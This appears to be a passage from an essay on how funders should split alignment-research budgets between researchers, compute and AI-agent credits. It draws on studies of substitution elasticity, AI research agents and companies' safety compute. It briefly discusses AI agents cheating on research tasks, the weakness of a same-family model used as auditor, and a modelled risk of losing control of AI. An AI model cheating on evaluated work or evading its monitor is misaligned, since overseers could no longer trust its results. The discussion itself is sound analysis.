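*Y* is the amount of research, *L* is labour in researcher-years and *K* is compute, for instance in GPU-hours. *A* measures how much a team achieves with given amounts of labour and compute, so better methods or management raise it. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour counts relative to compute. The exponent *r* controls how easily one input can replace the other.

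Economists usually convert *r* into the elasticity of substitution:

*s* = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*)

If *s* is 2, a fall of 1 per cent in the price of compute relative to labour raises the best ratio of compute to labour by about 2 per cent. If *s* is close to 0, the two inputs are like bicycle frames and wheels, and extra compute is useless without extra people. From this formula, the best division of spending is:

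compute spending ÷ labour spending = constant × (price of compute ÷ price of labour)^(1 − *s*)

As compute gets cheaper, its share of the budget should rise if *s* is above 1, because the exponent is then negative, and fall if *s* is below 1. Suppose a funder spends US$5 million on each input, which is the best split at current prices, and the price of compute then drops by three-quarters.

| Elasticity of substitution (*s*) | Best spending on compute | Amount of compute, compared with before | Amount of labour, compared with before |
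|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | US$2.0 million | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | US$3.3 million | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 | US$5.0 million | 4 times | Unchanged |
| 2 | US$8.0 million | 6.4 times | 0.4 times |
| 2.58 | US$9.0 million | 7.2 times | 0.2 times |

The funder gets more compute at every value of *s*. The disagreement is over whether the funder should spend the savings on more researchers or cut researchers to buy even more GPU-hours.

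### Two estimates for AI companies

Nobody has estimated *s* for academic alignment research. The nearest figures come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do research could speed up progress without more chips. Assuming that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, they estimated *s* from how the mix changed with prices:

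log(*K* ÷ *L*) = constant + *s* × log(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, which means that each can easily replace the other. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought so much more of it per employee that its share of their spending rose.

The second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. It gives an *s* of −0.10, which the theory doesn't allow but which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Computing became cheaper, but the largest models grew so fast that the price of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without such experiments. If compute is measured in calculations instead,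 the same spending suggests that compute can substitute for researchers.

The second estimate rests on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong. The equation's almost perfect fit to the data is not reassuring, because the estimates of training compute appear on both sides of it.

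The first estimate is sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. Whitfill and Wu call their alternative results qualitatively similar, but an estimate below 1 implies that cheaper compute should take a smaller share of the budget, not a larger one. There are also only 27 yearly observations.

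A university team that can answer its question on a small model is closer to the first case, because careful design can save it a lot of compute. A team that always wants to study the best open-weight model is closer to the second, because its experiments get more expensive as those models grow. In the example where prices fall by three-quarters, the compute budget would be either US$9 million or US$2 million, depending on which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is used. Given that uncertainty, a funder would do better to let grantees move money between salaries and compute during the project than to fix the split based on either estimate.

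### Access multiplies everything else

For closed models, the formula needs another term:

*Y* = *g* × *A*[*aLʳ* + (1 − *a*)*Kʳ*]^(1/*r*)

Here *g* is 1 if the developer allows the experiment and 0 if it doesn't. When *g* is 0, doubling the researchers and the GPU-hours still leaves the output at zero. *g* depends on both the model and the experiment. For an academic studying Claude, it is 1 for many behavioural tests but 0 for reading activations.

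Researchers may also lose access to a model partway through a project. If a project has a one-in-five chance of losing its model before it produces anything usable, its expected output is 80 per cent of what the formula gives. It would be the better investment only if its results were worth more than 1.25 times those of an equally expensive project on an open-weight model. Many evaluations of closed models would meet that threshold, because no other experiment can show how a widely used product behaves.

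### AI systems that do research

AI agents make the distinction between labour and compute less clear, because a funder can now buy some research work by the token. Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, gave AI models and human experts eight tasks, including choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model or person being tested only designed experiments and interpreted the results. The same separate AI agent wrote and ran the code in every attempt, using one H100 for up to 40 GPU-hours. At least two of the 24 experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

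The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost US$282 with Opus 5.5 and US$9,123 with an expert. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

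These figures could be read as a reason to replace junior researchers with credits, but a field that stopped hiring them would be short of experienced people several years later. An attempt by Opus 5.5 costs less than two and a half hours of an expert's pay, and a MATS stipend would cover 53 attempts. Students and fellows spend much of their time on this kind of work, trying variations on an experiment and reporting which did best. A senior researcher with US$100,000 of credits could try far more variations than one with a single assistant.

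The opposite view is that cheap experiments make human judgement scarcer, because someone still has to choose the question and decide whether to believe the answer. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test how well models choose problems, but they found that models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A funder that paid for thousands of such experiments without paying anyone to check them could end up with many false findings.

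Alignment research also rarely has a clear score to aim for. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. With so few tasks, that fall could be due to chance. The human experts also hadn't faced the harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with them. Still, the harder version is more relevant, because a researcher studying deception usually has to work out what to measure before she can improve it.

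None of the models' 540 final submissions and none of the human experts' submissions contained a component that was new to the published literature, so the experts had no advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn banned the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The study therefore doesn't cover a researcher working with a model, which is the arrangement most funders would pay for.

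People have a clearer advantage over models in other tests of office and research work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

When agents take over part of a research project, the remaining human work becomes more valuable. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, 60 for coding and running experiments and 40 for choosing the question and checking the results. If agents cut the 60 hours to 5, the project takes 45 hours, and human judgement accounts for 89 per cent of the time instead of 40. Even if agents did their part instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that in AI companies, too, a shortage of human labour reduces the value of running more agents if agents can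 do only some of the research.

The human share may not stay at 40 hours. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as interdependent tasks, some of which only people can do, and assumes that these people-only tasks become fewer as AI improves. For a grant that starts in 2027, the case for paying experienced people to check results is stronger than the case for replacing them, because Jaffe and Sherburn found AI weak at that work. The case for hiring people mainly to run routine experiments is already weak. Entry-level posts remain worthwhile if they teach people to design controls and judge evidence.

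Checking is even harder when the AI systems doing the research resemble the ones being studied. Jaffe and Sherburn used an auditor based on Opus 5.5 to look for cheating, and it found none in the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or three other leading models. They manually confirmed the cases the auditor flagged, but this would not have revealed any cheating it missed. A funder could require that a person or a different developer's model audit a random sample of the runs.

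Spending credits on a model can also save GPU-hours, but the hours saved may be worth less than the credits. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became an estimated 1.38 times as efficient, though it may not have improved at all. The extra thinking added 53 per cent to the cost, or roughly US$140 a run, and would have saved at most 11 GPU-hours, worth about US$28. On a Kimi K3 retraining run that costs US$403,000, the same proportional saving would be worth about US$110,000. Paying a model to plan carefully therefore makes most sense before the largest experiments.

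### Should a funder buy credits in advance?

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). They looked for the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on each of five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, and about half as fast two years later.

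Other measures show much smaller savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found from 21,024 advertised prices that the quality-adjusted price of AI services roughly halved in a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. The quality adjustment also depends heavily on the choice of tests. For mathematics alone, *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems and 3.2-fold on another.

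The price that matters to a funder depends on what the model is for. A team that uses AI to write code or sort transcripts can switch to the cheapest model that is good enough, so it benefits from the fall in prices that Roodman and Bye measured. A team evaluating the newest closed model has to use that model and pay whatever its developer charges, and long agent runs use a lot of tokens. Based on Zhu's finding, that team should budget for no saving per run.

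A team with a three-year grant should not buy all its credits at the start, because prepaid credits tie it to one company and to models that may be obsolete by the second year. The exception is a purchase that also secures something not normally for sale, such as a promise to keep a model version available.

### The companies' own safety compute

AI companies face a larger version of the same budgeting problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that starts by giving 50 per cent of its compute to making models more capable, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers. Gan assumes this starting split and compares it with figures from Anthropic, where safety took about 6 per cent of research compute in one week of 2026 and paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 per cent of compute spending.

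In the model, AI advances over 18 months from automating coding to outperforming top human experts, and at full speed there is a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of it. A regulator wants to lower that risk but limits how much service customers can lose and how long each advance can be delayed. More compute for safety produces more knowledge, with diminishing returns:

rate of safety learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5 per cent)

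The first half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a company finds out by watching its products in use. Raising the safety share from 5 to 14.8 per cent speeds up learning by 36 per cent. The higher share is the most that customers could fund at a constant rate within the limit on lost services.

The regulator does better by using more of the safety compute early, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. With that timing, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the starting risk is lower. The safety compute should come from customers alone if they can use more than 63.5 per cent of the company's compute once the advance is complete. Otherwise, capability research should give up some too.

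The percentages are not estimates of the real danger, because Gan took the underlying risks from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The argument about timing is more widely useful, because it holds whenever early knowledge still applies to later models. It also counts against waiting for AI to get cheaper before funding safety research. A funder can instead hire researchers and start experiments now, and buy credits only as the team needs them.

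Even a 5 per cent share is a very large sum by public standards. Anthropic spent nearly US$10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, or close to US$40 billion a year. If Anthropic followed Gan's split and put 5 per cent of that into safety compute, it would spend about US$2 billion a year, enough to pay for six Isambard-AIs at £225 million (about US$300 million) each. The British government's Alignment Project has £27 million (roughly US$36 million) in total. Anthropic's actual figure is probably lower, because its 6 per cent was a share of research compute alone and covered just one week.

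Adding the funder's US$10 million to a company's US$2 billion safety budget would increase that budget by 0.5 per cent and, by Gan's formula, speed up learning by about 0.125 per cent. At a university, the same money could pay for 15 people and their computing for two years, and they could publish results unwelcome to the company.
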